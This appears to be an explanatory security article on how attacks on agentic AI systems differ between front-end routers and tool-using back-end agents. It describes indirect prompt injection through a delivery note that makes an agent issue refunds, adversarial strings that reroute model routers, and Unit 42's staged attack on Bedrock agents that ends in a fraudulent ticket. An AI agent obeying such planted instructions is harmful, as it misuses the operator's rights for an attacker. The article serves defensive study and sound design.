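# Agentic AI systems with tools: how the attack surface of back-end agents differs from that of the front-end router

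## What makes an AI system agentic, and how a request reaches the tools

An agentic AI system is software in which a language model picks actions, has other programs carry them out, and uses the results to pick the next action. Companies build such systems for customer service, programming, research and office work. Many have two layers. A lightweight front-end router receives each request and decides where to send it, and one or more back-end agents do the work with tools such as a command line, a web search or a link to a payment provider. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put something into the system or get something out of it. The two layers have different attack surfaces because they read different text and have different permissions.

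Suppose an online lamp shop has an assistant on its website. A customer writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken and that she wants her £40 back. The front end recognises a refund request and sends it to an orders agent. The agent looks up the order, checks it against the shop's returns policy, and calls the payment provider's API (application programming interface, the commands one program uses to operate another) to return the money.

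### Agentic as a matter of degree

Older AI textbooks define an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. That would include a thermostat, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues note in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). Writers on language models use the term more narrowly for a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out through a tool, and reading the result before choosing again.

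Even so, it is often unclear whether a given product qualifies. Instead of adding another definition, Kapoor and colleagues collected from existing ones the factors that make a system count as more agentic, and found three clusters. The first is environment and goals. A system is more agentic if it works across many kinds of task, over a long time, amid unexpected changes, and towards a goal that nobody has told it how to reach. The second is supervision. A system that takes a request in plain language and then acts alone is more agentic than one that needs a person to watch it. The third is design, which covers planning, tool use, and whether the model itself determines what happens next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) adopt this view in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* and describe a spectrum of agency.

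A system is therefore more agentic the further it pursues a goal over several steps, with tools and without a person deciding each step. If the lamp shop answered every refund question with a link to its returns policy, hardly anybody would call that agentic. An assistant that looks up the order and drafts a refund for an employee to approve is more agentic, and one that pays the customer on its own is more agentic still.

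*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) counts a system as agentic only if it puts together its own sequence of actions and those actions change the state of other systems, which separates it from a chat assistant. The second condition reflects a real difference in risk, because errors then spread into records and later decisions. But it is a little too strict for studying attacks. An agent that only reads private records and fetches web pages changes nothing, yet the web addresses it requests can carry those records to whoever runs the site.

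Developers also distinguish between workflows and agents. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines workflows as systems where the programmer fixes the path in code in advance, and agents as systems where the model directs its own process and tool use. In the lamp shop's assistant, the front end is a workflow with a single decision, and the orders agent is an agent by this definition.

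### The loop

Triedman and colleagues describe the usual cycle as thought, action and observation: the model writes some reasoning, asks for an action, and receives the outcome as new text. The word "asks" is exact here. A tool is a function the model can ask for, such as running a command, calling an API or fetching a web page, and as Anthropic's *How tool use works* makes plain, the model never runs anything on its own. It produces a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, passes it text and carries out the tool calls it asks for. In the shop, a refund takes this course:

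1. The harness sends the model the shop's standing instructions, a list of tools with the form of their arguments, and the customer's message.
2. The model writes a line of reasoning (the order's details have to come first) and a request for the order-lookup tool with the argument 4417. It stops there, and its output carries a mark that it is waiting for a tool.
3. The harness queries the shop's database and gets back a record: one lamp, £40, delivered on Tuesday, and whatever the customer typed in the delivery-note field.
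4. The harness adds the record to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again.
5. The model compares the record with the returns policy and requests the refund tool, with the order number and the amount.
6. The harness calls the payment provider, receives a confirmation and sends that back to the model in the same way.
7. The model writes a reply to the customer and asks for no further tool. The harness treats this as the end of the loop and delivers the reply.

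The model receives each tool's description and results, but not its code. It retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the history every time. Any text that came in at step 3 is therefore still in the model's input when it makes a decision about money at step 5.

Anthropic runs some tools on its own servers, including web search, page fetching and code execution. The model may search, read and search again several times before the developer's application receives anything. This saves the developer work, but the application can inspect the search results only after the model has read them.

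### Four parts that can stand at the front

A router is a front-end component that reads a request and decides which model or agent handles it. People use the word for components with different jobs, and they also confuse routers with supervisors and filters.

Some routers choose between models to save money. Anthropic's guide gives the example of sending easy, common questions to a small, cheap model and unusual ones to a more capable model. When Kapoor and colleagues compared agents on a set of 164 programming problems in 2024, they found that agents with similar accuracy could differ in cost by a factor of almost a hundred. This kind of router affects the quality and cost of the answer, but in a simple design it doesn't affect which tools are available, because both models would receive the same ones.

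Other routers choose between specialised agents, and that choice determines which tools are available. The same guide describes a customer-service system that sorts general questions, refund requests and technical support into separate processes, each with its own instructions and tools. *Orchestration and handoffs*, part of OpenAI's documentation, includes a short code sample in which a triage agent can pass a conversation to a billing agent or a refund agent. OpenAI calls this transfer a handoff. The specialist takes control and writes the next reply, and the handoff can include a filtered version of the conversation so far. Agents behind the front-end router can also route requests. In a worked example on investment analysis, OpenAI notes that each agent in a handoff design has information about the others and can decide when to defer to one of them.

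A supervisor, also called an orchestrator, keeps control of the task: it splits the work, sends the parts to other agents and combines their answers. Suppose the lamp customer also wants to change the address on a second order and asks whether a certain bulb fits. A supervisor would send out three jobs and write one reply. OpenAI describes this as a manager that calls specialists as if they were tools, and recommends it where one agent should remain responsible for the final answer. The two arrangements can coexist. AWS's *Introducing multi-agent collaboration capability for Amazon Bedrock (preview)* describes a choice between a full supervisor and one that first tries to pass simple requests straight to a single agent.

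The important difference for an attacker is that a supervisor reads its agents' reports and uses them to decide which agent to call next, whereas a router that hands off a request can finish its work before any tool has run. Triedman and colleagues divide the content of these reports into data, the actual content, and metadata, such as error messages and progress updates. Text from a web page or a file can get into both, and the researchers used false error reports to get three multi-agent frameworks to run malicious code.

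A filter does the least of the four, since it only admits or refuses a request and doesn't choose where it goes. The general term is guardrail, a filter or classifier that checks text going into or out of a model. Anthropic recommends having one model screen a query while another answers it, because a single model doing both at once tends to perform worse.

Real products combine these roles. A router that can refuse a request is also a filter, and a supervisor may well have a few tools of its own. Back-end agents receive work from a router or supervisor and have the tools to carry it out.

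### Connectors, credentials and the right to act

The orders agent reaches the payment provider through a connector, a tool that links an agent to another service through that service's API, using stored credentials. A credential may be a password, a key or an access token (a string of characters that proves somebody has granted access). In a careful design, the harness or the connector holds the payment key and keeps it out of the text the model reads. This prevents theft of the key through the model's output, but anyone who can steer the model's choice of tool can still misuse the key's permissions without seeing the key.

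Each connector used to need its own code, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published as an open standard in November 2024, replaces this with a common format. In the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the host is the AI application, the client is the component inside it that manages a connection, and the server is the program that offers tools or data. The specification uses "connector" for the client, while Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) uses it for the servers a user can attach to Claude, such as the one for the payment company Stripe.

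A tool call in MCP is a short message. Model Context Protocol (2026) published an example with the July 2026 version of the standard. It contains the method (a tool call), the name of the tool (search), the argument (otters), and the name and version of the application that sent it. A refund would look much the same, with an order number and an amount instead of the search term. The message does not record whose words led the model to send it. The payment provider can verify that the shop's software is entitled to issue refunds, but it cannot tell from the message whether the shop's policy or a stranger's text prompted this one. The July 2026 version also repeats the method and the tool's name in the message's header, so that a gateway in between can block a tool by name. A gateway that reads only those two entries can detect a refund but cannot see its amount.

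The standard is widely used. The project counts close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, though downloads measure programmers' activity better than the number of working systems. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in the company's directory and describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once, so that employees find it connected when they first log in. An employee may therefore have a live connector without having set it up.

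Model Context Protocol provides less protection than its popularity might suggest. Authorisation is optional, and servers that run on the user's own machine are meant to take their credentials from that machine's environment. Model Context Protocol (2026) states that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but "should" in a technical standard is a recommendation, so a developer who leaves out the approval step can still conform. The July version makes one kind of approval easier to build. A server can answer a call with a request for more input, and the application repeats the call once it has the answer. The shop's payment server could use this to request confirmation before any refund above £100.

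Much therefore depends on which rights the shop gives its agent. Under the rule of least privilege, a component gets only the rights its task needs. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives three criteria for judging a tool: what data it can access, what it can change, and whether it can communicate with the outside. By these criteria, the shop should avoid a key that can send any sum to any account. A key that can return at most the original price, and only to the original card, is enough to refund the lamp customer and much less useful to a thief.

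A confused deputy is a component with legitimate access rights that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The idea is older than language models; Triedman and colleagues trace it to a 1988 paper. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a case that doesn't require a model to make a mistake. A proxy server uses the same fixed identity with an outside service for all its users. When a user approves access, the outside service stores a cookie in her browser to remember the approval. An attacker then registers an application with the proxy and sends her a link. When she clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the access code goes to the attacker. The proxy can prevent this by asking for consent separately for each application.

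In the lamp shop the parts compare as follows.

| Part | Reads | Decides | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (guardrail) | The customer's message, or the reply on its way out | Admit or refuse | Nothing beyond the power to block |
| Router between models | The customer's message | Cheap or expensive model | Access to the models |
| Router between agents | The customer's message | Which agent takes over | A list of agents |
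| Supervisor | The message and every report that agents send back | Which agents to call, in what order, with what task | The right to give agents work |
| Orders agent | The forwarded request, order records, delivery notes, tool results | Which tool to request, with which arguments | The order-lookup and refund tools |
| Harness | The agent's structured requests | Whether a request passes the rules in its code | The tool programs and often the credentials |
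| Payment connector | Order number and amount | Whether the call is valid | The key to the shop's payment account |

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Most attacks on agents use prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the developer's. For example, a customer might claim in the chat window that the returns policy changed this morning and that the shop now refunds double. The router, the filter and the orders agent all receive this text.

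In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are hidden in a page, file or record that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. For example, a fraudster orders a cheap bulb and fills the delivery-note field with instructions to the shop's AI. The next morning, an employee asks the assistant which orders have delivery problems. The router forwards this harmless question, and the filter checks only the question, because the note does not pass through the front end that morning. The orders agent then opens the records and reads the note. If it follows the instructions, it issues a refund with the shop's own rights and so becomes a confused deputy.

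A capable model can fall for this because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, there is no clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Older software can have such a separation. For example, a programmer can send a database its command and the customer's entry separately, and the database will not execute the entry, whatever it contains. A language model receives the shop's instructions, the employee's question and the delivery note as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments on which it computes, and the same computation handles them all. Labels mark where each part came from, but the model has only learned from examples to give them weight, and this can fail on wording it has not seen. In Anthropic's interface, a tool result even goes back inside a user message, though in a block that identifies it as a tool result.

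Making the agent ignore everything in a record that resembles an instruction would not help much, because the agent's work is to act on what it reads. A request for a missing order number in an error message has the form of an instruction, as does a note to the courier to leave the parcel with a neighbour. The agent should respond sensibly to both.

Some developers train models to rank standing instructions above text from outside. The Frontier Model Forum describes the remaining failures as probabilistic and hard to predict, and advises against relying on detection alone. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reached its stated goal. The rate should be reported with the goal, because the harm depends on both. A 20 per cent success rate at getting a router to pick the expensive model is a nuisance, but the same rate at getting a refund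 from the orders agent would ruin the shop, since the fraudster can keep placing orders.

The same brief cites a rule of thumb, which practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", that an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The rule concerns data theft. The fraudulent refund requires only untrusted content and a tool that moves money, without private data or an outgoing message.

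### Five questions for comparing attacks

Attacks on these systems use many different techniques, and reports tend to focus on the ingenious parts. Asking the same five questions about each attack makes them easier to compare. The refund example shows how much the answers can differ within a single product.

1. Whose text gets in? The shop's router reads what the person in the chat window types. The orders agent reads that too, and in addition anything a past customer has left in a record.
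2. What can the part decide? The router picks one destination from a short list. The agent chooses tools, arguments and the number of steps.
3. Which rights does it hold? The router can reach agents and has no key to anything else. The agent can draw on the payment account through its connector.
4. What is the worst result? A router that errs sends a customer to the wrong place, which is serious only if the wrong place has powerful tools. An agent that errs can pay out money, and a later correction may not bring it back.
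5. What stops it? The candidates are a filter, the model's training, a person who approves the call, a rule in the harness and a limit on the credential itself. A limit on the payment key holds even when the model has been fooled, whereas a sentence in the agent's instructions holds for as long as the model follows it.

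## Attacks on the router itself: sending a question to the wrong model

A router that chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one usually works by scoring. A small classifier reads the query q and computes a number S(q), an estimate of how much the query needs the strong model. The operator sets a threshold t, and the router applies one rule:

R(q) = the strong model if S(q) ≥ t, and the weak model otherwise.

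The threshold t determines how many queries go to the strong model, and therefore how much the operator pays. An operator who wants to send half of the traffic there scores a sample of typical queries and sets t at the median score. This works only while users send queries like those in the sample. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) applied a threshold set using chat conversations to exam questions and school mathematics, and about 98 per cent of the queries went to the strong model without any attack.

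Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Rome Attack*, illustrate an attack with a query that asks for the capital of France. The router gives the weak model, Mistral 8x7B, a score of 0.64 and the strong model, GPT-4, a score of 0.36, so Mistral answers. With a meaningless string added to the end of the query, the scores become 0.44 and 0.56, and GPT-4 answers. The two scores add up to one and the higher one wins, so this is the rule above with GPT-4's score as S(q) and t at 0.5. The string raised S(q) by 0.20 without making the question any harder. If the operator had set t at 0.6, Mistral would still have answered.

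### How an attacker finds the string

Shafran and colleagues find such strings by trial and error. They start with ten copies of one token. In each round, they pick a random position, try 32 random replacements there, and keep the version with the highest score. They stop after 100 rounds, or sooner if 25 rounds bring no improvement. For the slowest router they tested, this took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

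To get a string that works on any query, they score the string c alone, with no query after it. With some routers, adding a query often lowers the score. The method still works because the search pushes S(c) so high that the score of string and query together usually stays above t, whatever the query is about.

Plain instructions work much less well. The researchers tried four wordings that told the router to treat the query as complex. A few combinations of wording and router succeeded, but on school mathematics, all four wordings made one router send the weak model every query it would otherwise have sent to the strong one. These routers turn text into a number and do not follow instructions, so attacking them is more like getting past a spam filter than like prompt injection.

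*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared one router's internal representations of simple and complex queries, with and without an attack string. Simple queries with a string formed a tight cluster, well away from ordinary simple queries and closer to the complex ones.

### Success rates, and how far the bill can rise

Shafran and colleagues attacked four open-source routers. One compares a query with past queries for which people had chosen the better answer. Another predicts each model's performance by matrix factorisation, a technique also used to recommend films. The other two are language models trained for the task, one based on BERT, which is small and old, and the other on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The researchers set each router's threshold so that roughly half of queries went to the strong model. They tested ten strings per router on 72 open-ended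 questions, 100 multiple-choice questions and 100 school mathematics problems.

The upgrade rate is the share of queries bound for the weak model that the string moved to the strong one. In the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the router's parameters, it averaged 93.9 per cent. In the black-box setting, where the attacker has only a different router to practise on, it averaged 70.2 per cent, rising to 81.3 per cent with strings of 20 tokens. The average downgrade rate, the share of queries that moved from the strong model to the weak one, was only 1.2 per cent in the black-box setting, so an attacker can add the string to every query without working out where each would have gone.

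The effects of the same strings varied widely across commercial routing services. At Unify, they moved between 79 and 91 per cent of the queries that would have gone to the weak model to GPT-4o, and the cost of the test queries rose by a factor of 1.7. NotDiamond was already sending 82 per cent of the queries to GPT-4o, and the strings moved only 15 to 21 per cent of the rest. At OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings sent every query to GPT-4o, while the others had no effect.

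How far the bill can rise depends on the mix of traffic before the attack. Suppose a share f of the queries already goes to the strong model at a cost of C each, and the rest go to the weak model at a cost of c each. If the answers keep their usual length, a completely successful attack multiplies the bill by

C / (f·C + (1 − f)·c).

Operators who save the most by routing have the most to lose from these attacks. If a router normally sends half of its queries to the strong model, an attack can at most double the bill, however cheap the weak model is. OpenRouter had sent only 4 per cent of the test queries to GPT-4o, so the bill could rise much further, and an adversarial string that worked raised it from $0.03 to $0.25.

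A black-box attacker of this kind still needs a practice router that resembles the target. Tang and colleagues build one by sending the target 120 queries, recording which model it picks each time, and training a combination of open-source routers and a small new one to make the same choices. They then use this copy to search for a suffix of up to 30 tokens. For OpenRouter, the 120 queries cost $0.98. The suffix raised the share of queries sent to expensive models from 27 to 74 per cent, averaged over six sets of questions, and the price per token rose 2.7 times on one set and 2.9 times on another.

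The 27 per cent figure is unreliable because OpenRouter's choices without the suffix varied widely over three runs. The study's success rate also counts queries that would have gone to an expensive model anyway, so it means little without the rate before the attack. For one open-source router, P2L, the rate rose only from 67 to 74 per cent, and a stock phrase asking for step-by-step reasoning did just as well.

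### Higher cost, worse answers, weaker safeguards

Zhang and colleagues distinguished three things an attacker could gain and tested each on the same four open-source routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. They used three attack methods. The first requires full access to the router, and the second requires only its scores. The third requires no access to the router under attack. It uses a language model to analyze a collection of complex queries and write a readable prefix that shares their features.

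An attacker can most easily use the string to raise the operator's bill. A competitor of the lamp shop could send the shop's assistant thousands of trivial questions with the string attached, and the shop would pay the strong model's price for each answer. If an application charges less per query than the strong model costs, a customer could also use the string to get more than she pays for. In a smaller test by Shafran and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62–68 per cent to 85–90 per cent.

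An attacker can also harm users by searching for strings that lower the score, so that hard questions get weak answers. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker intercepts a user's queries and adds the string. This is a strong assumption, since someone who can rewrite messages from a shop's customers could simply change their orders. It would be more practical to hide the string in text that people copy into their own questions, a possibility that Shafran and colleagues leave to future work. On the matrix-factorisation router, adding such strings cut the share of mathematics problems answered correctly from 38 to 15 per cent.

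The most serious gain for an attacker is access to a model with weaker safeguards. The attacker is again the user, who wants an answer that the strong model would refuse. Zhang and colleagues assembled 250 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training). GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4 per cent of them and Mixtral to 76 per cent. When the matrix-factorisation router chose between the two models, the strongest attack raised the rate of harmful answers from 42.8 to 73.4 per cent. The same method did not raise the rate with the Llama-based router.

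Averaged across the nine published combinations of router and method, the attacks succeeded about 80 per cent of the time at raising the cost of answering school mathematics problems, 47 per cent at worsening the answers to the same problems, and 33 per cent at redirecting harmful prompts to the weak model. The average success rate of above 80 per cent given in the study's conclusion therefore fits only the attacks on cost.

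Pushing a score down is harder because a string of odd tokens makes a query look more complex. Some strings that the researchers had optimised to lower the score raised it instead. Shafran and colleagues saw this with the Llama-based router too. Their downward strings moved at most 5 per cent of its strong-model queries to the weak model, but moved between 21 and 55 per cent of its weak-model queries to the strong one. Operators can take some reassurance from the more dangerous attack being less reliable, but little if their router uses matrix factorisation.

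### The claim about GPT-5's router

OpenAI released GPT-5 to a mass audience in August 2025 with a router. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the router chose between faster and slower variants, switching to deeper reasoning for questions it classified as needing it. Many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model, and they complained about uneven answers and a loss of control.

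A week after her article, Adversa AI's *PROMISQROUTE* claimed that a few words could make this router choose a model with weaker safeguards. Staff at the company, which sells AI security services, gave GPT-5 an old jailbreak in the default mode, and the model refused. When they added a short request for a quick and casual reply before the jailbreak, the model complied almost at once. When they selected the Thinking model by hand, it refused after nearly a minute.

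The demonstration is consistent with rerouting but does not prove it. Adversa AI inferred the change of model from the speed of the reply, and admits that in one of its tests it has no guarantee which model answered. The added words also reach the answering model, so they may have made the same model less careful without affecting the router. The firm also gives no success rate over repeated trials, so the result could be due to chance.

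Zhang and colleagues call the episode a real hijacking of GPT-5's router and repeat an estimate that routing saves OpenAI $1.86 billion a year. They cite Adversa AI for both claims, so their paper does not independently confirm either one. Adversa AI warns readers not to treat its cost estimates as ground truth.

Tang and colleagues independently tested whether added text could push GPT-5's router in the opposite direction, towards the expensive model. They put 50 questions to GPT-5 in its automatic mode, with and without a suffix they had developed against OpenRouter. ChatGPT did not reveal which model had answered, so they inferred it with a classifier trained to tell Thinking answers from Instant answers by their wording. The average probability of a Thinking answer rose from 0.41 without the suffix to 0.69 with it, while genuine Thinking answers scored 0.87 and genuine Instant answers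 0.23. These results suggest that added text could push the router towards the expensive model, but they do not support the claim that an attacker could reach a less safe one.

OpenAI has also used routing as a safeguard. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a test in which individual messages on sensitive and emotional topics could be sent to a reasoning model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He was responding to complaints from GPT-4o users and did not discuss jailbreaks.

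ChatGPT no longer routes every user's questions by difficulty. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for the Free and Go plans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users now got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts their number in the hundreds of millions. Paying users kept the router. TechRadar's *ChatGPT facilite enfin le choix du bon modèle*, from the spring of 2026, describes automatic choice by the complexity of the question as on by default. In October 2026 OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-6, with Sol for paid plans and the less capable Luna for Free and Go, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers* reports. It is unclear whether paying users still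 had automatic switching after that change.

### Filters in front of the router

A defence for a router has to be cheap, because a check that costs as much as the strong model cancels the saving. One cheap option is to filter queries by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Random tokens have high perplexity. In one test by Shafran and colleagues, the filter caught 97 per cent of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the normal ones. They then changed the search to select for strings with ordinary perplexity, and the same filter caught none. The new strings were somewhat weaker but still diverted between 51 and 100 per cent of the weak model's queries to the strong model, depending on the router and the type of question.

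Zhang and colleagues found that other standard defences were no better. Prompt Guard, Meta's detector for injections and jailbreaks, flagged nearly all normal queries along with the attacks. A majority vote among the four routers had almost no effect, because the strings that worked against one router mostly worked against the others.

Their own detector, RerouteGuard, is a small language model that compares each new query with four known normal ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons indicate an attack. This takes 0.009 seconds. They report a detection accuracy of 100 per cent, but give the false-positive rate as under 4 per cent in the paper's conclusion and under 2.5 per cent in its introduction. The test strings were new to the detector but came from the same three attack methods as the training strings, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect a new method.

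Accuracy on genuinely complex queries was 96 per cent, so about one in 25 legitimate hard questions would be blocked. In a test where an attacker with full access optimised against the router and the detector together, 26 to 32 per cent of attempts succeeded. That is a large improvement on no defence, but an attacker who can retry without penalty will get through.

### The five questions for a model router

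This kind of router receives the query and any text the application adds to it. The attacker is therefore normally the user, or otherwise someone who controls part of what the user sends. The router only decides which model answers, and its only permission is to call those models at the operator's expense.

When the models have no tools, the worst result of misrouting is a harmful answer to a user who was trying to get one. The other results are a larger bill and a poor answer. The lamp shop's order records don't change, and no customer receives an improper refund.

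Limits outside the router can contain each of these attacks. Shafran and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each user, adjusted so that nobody gets much more than the usual share of the strong model, though an attacker can evade this by opening new accounts. A cap on total spending holds no matter how well the attacker's string works, but service gets worse once the shop reaches the cap. Against harmful answers, Adversa AI recommends putting the same safety filter behind every model. This is sound advice regardless of the quality of the firm's evidence, because an attacker then gains less by reaching the weak model.

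The answers change if the chosen model has tools, which none of the three academic studies tested. If both models behind the shop's router can call the refund tool, rerouting lets the attacker pick the one that is easier to fool. If only one of them can, as with a router between specialised agents, rerouting may also get his message to the model that can issue refunds.

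## Amazon Bedrock: passing instructions through the router to a chosen agent

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that companies use to build applications with language models. From December 2024, developers could combine several Bedrock agents into a team. The feature left preview on 10 March 2025, according to AWS News Feed's *Amazon Bedrock announces general availability of multi-agent collaboration* (2025). Team members can have different tools, so an attacker who can get text to a particular member can also influence which tools run.

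A team consists of a supervisor and some specialised agents, which AWS calls collaborators. The developer describes each collaborator's job in a few sentences, and the supervisor uses these descriptions to assign work. AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of a mortgage assistant with one collaborator for existing mortgages, one for new applications and one for general questions. Each agent, including the supervisor, can have its own tools, searchable documents and guardrail.

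The developer chooses between two modes. In Supervisor Mode, every request goes to the supervisor. As AWS describes it, the supervisor splits or paraphrases the request, calls collaborators one after another or in parallel, and reads their answers to decide whether any work remains. In Supervisor with Routing Mode, a lightweight router reads the request first. To save time, it sends a simple request straight to one collaborator, whose answer goes back to the user, bypassing the supervisor. A complex or ambiguous request goes to the supervisor, which then works as in the other mode and may ask the user a follow-up question.

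This router is a language model with a prompt. AWS's *Enhance agent's accuracy using advanced prompt templates in Amazon Bedrock* lists a "routing classifier" among the standard prompts a developer can edit. Because the router can follow instructions in the user's message, it is open to prompt injection like any other language model. Plain instructions mostly failed against the routers that Shafran and colleagues attacked, which turned each query into a number.

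### From the chat window to a chosen agent

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes how an ordinary user could attack such a team. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that advertises its own AI protection products in the study.

The researchers used their own AWS accounts to test an energy-management assistant from a public AWS workshop. It had a supervisor and three collaborators, one each for forecasting energy consumption, advising on solar panels, and dealing with peak load, the hours of highest demand. All ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with Bedrock's default prompts. The attacker was a legitimate user who could only type into the chat window. Bedrock's guardrails were off, and so was its pre-processing step, in which a model checks whether a message is safe before the agents receive it.

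In the first of the attack's four stages, the attacker finds out which mode the application uses. Unit 42 wrote a single message with two conditional instructions. One referred to a tag around the list of agents, which occurs only in the router's default prompt, and the other to the name of a messaging tool, which occurs only in the supervisor's. A router would forward the message to the first agent on the list, which would reply with a set phrase, and a supervisor would reply with a different phrase. In the test, Supervisor Mode produced a greeting and routing mode an apology, so the attacker could tell the mode from the reply. The message depended on the exact wording of the default prompts, so it would probably be useless if a developer had rewritten them.

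In the second stage, the attacker finds out which agents exist. The supervisor's prompt contains their names and descriptions. The router's prompt lists them too, but the router is a poor source because it doesn't write replies to the user. In routing mode, the attacker's question reaches the supervisor only if the router finds no single agent that fits. Unit 42 asked what the whole team could do, which was outside every collaborator's field. In the lamp shop, a question about order 4417 would go straight to the orders agent, while a question about what all the shop's assistants can do would go to the supervisor. The same question works in Supervisor Mode, where the supervisor receives everything.

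Bedrock's default prompt includes an instruction not to reveal information about the supervisor's tools or agents. Unit 42 bypassed it by asking for a general description of what each agent does, in a form that another virtual assistant could use. The supervisor gave no exact names, but it described each agent's job, which was enough for the attacker to refer to an agent by its function.

In the third stage, the attacker sends instructions to one agent. In routing mode, the request now has to look narrow, so that it reaches the agent in the attacker's own words and the agent replies directly to the attacker. Unit 42 did this by clearly referring to the target agent's subject, such as peak load optimisation. A broader request would have gone to the supervisor, which might have reworded it or sent parts of it to other agents.

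The router makes no error at this stage, because the request is about peak load and a perfectly accurate router would send it to the same agent. A more accurate router would have been a defence against the attacks on model routers, which worked only because the router misjudged how hard a question was, but here it would only deliver the attacker's text more reliably.

In Supervisor Mode, the attacker needs the supervisor to pass his text to the target agent unchanged. Unit 42's request identified the target by its function, told the supervisor to use its messaging tool, and asked it to pass on the text without paraphrasing or summarising. The supervisor paraphrases as part of its normal work, which could have removed details the attack needed.

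In the fourth stage, the agent acts on the instructions. Unit 42 demonstrated this with three attacks. Two extracted information, and the third used a tool.

### Instructions and tool descriptions as reconnaissance

In one demonstration in Supervisor Mode, the researchers asked the solar-panel agent to describe its role, goals, limits and use of tools, wording the request to avoid the rule against revealing the prompt. The agent paraphrased its instructions without revealing the exact text, but a reader could still infer its tasks and operating rules.

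In another, they asked the peak-load agent similar questions about its tools, in routing mode. The agent gave each tool's purpose, required inputs and output. This is most of what the developer tells the model about a tool, so it is also most of what anyone needs to write a request that leads to a valid call.

Neither disclosure costs the operator money directly, but both help an attacker prepare, which security specialists call reconnaissance. Suppose a customer of the lamp shop learns that the refund tool takes an order number and an amount, and that the shop's payment server requires confirmation above £100. He can then request £99 to avoid the confirmation. He may also learn of a tool the shop never mentions to customers, such as one that issues vouchers. He now needs fewer attempts, so the shop has fewer odd messages to notice. He still can't be sure the description is right, because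 a language model may misreport its own instructions, and only a successful call would confirm it.

Unit 42 presents its results as a progression from disclosure to misuse, but did not test whether the misuse depends on the disclosure. The tool descriptions came from the peak-load agent, while the misused tool belonged to the solar-panel agent. An attacker might also guess that a support agent can open tickets. Developers are safer if they assume that users will learn the prompts and tool descriptions, and give the tools limits that work even when everybody knows them.

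### The fraudulent ticket

The solar-panel agent has a tool for creating support tickets for problems that it cannot resolve automatically. In Supervisor Mode, Unit 42 researchers sent the agent an instruction to create a ticket with a customer number and description that they supplied. In the description, they claimed that a hardware failure had led to overcharging and requested a large refund and free credits. The agent called the tool, and the tool's log contained their content.

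The attacker supplied a customer number and a text requesting money. The study does not show a payment, although Unit 42 writes that the ticket "issues a refund and credits to the attacker". The operator's loss depends on how the ticket is handled. An employee who checks the billing record will probably reject the claim, but one who trusts tickets from the company's own system may approve it. Software that pays out automatically would pay the attacker. If another agent reads the ticket, the attacker's text also becomes an indirect prompt injection against that agent, like the delivery note in the lamp shop.

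Of the three demonstrations, only the disclosure of tool descriptions went through the router. The ticket instruction went through the supervisor. It might also have worked in routing mode, where the router forwards a narrow request directly to the agent, but Unit 42 did not publish that result.

### What the guardrail result shows

Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. AWS suggested turning on Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks, and Unit 42 confirmed that it stopped all the attacks in the study. The fault was therefore in the application's configuration, which AWS regards as the customer's responsibility. AWS's *Prompt injection security* compares this arrangement to database security, where AWS secures the database engine and the customer prevents SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database through an entry field. The comparison makes the customer's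 task look easier than it is. AWS's own guide to indirect prompt injection, *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, says that programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, whereas no single measure prevents indirect prompt injection.

A test with the guardrail off shows how well the rest of the application resists an attack. Here, neither the rule against disclosure nor the ticket tool's intended purpose stopped the attacks. If the guardrail misses a message, the model and its default prompts may not stop it. Unit 42 reports neither the number of attempts nor the success rate, so the test does not show how often the attacks succeed. The test also used only one model, so the results may not apply to others.

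The test conditions are realistic for a developer who accepts the defaults. Bedrock agents have no guardrail until the developer attaches one, and in AWS's demonstration introducing the feature, the presenter mentioned guardrails as an option but left the settings unchanged. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether the pre-processing step is on by default. *PromptConfiguration*, in the programmers' reference, lists it as disabled, while *Configure advanced prompts*, in the user guide, lists it as enabled. Unit 42 does not estimate how many live applications run without either protection.

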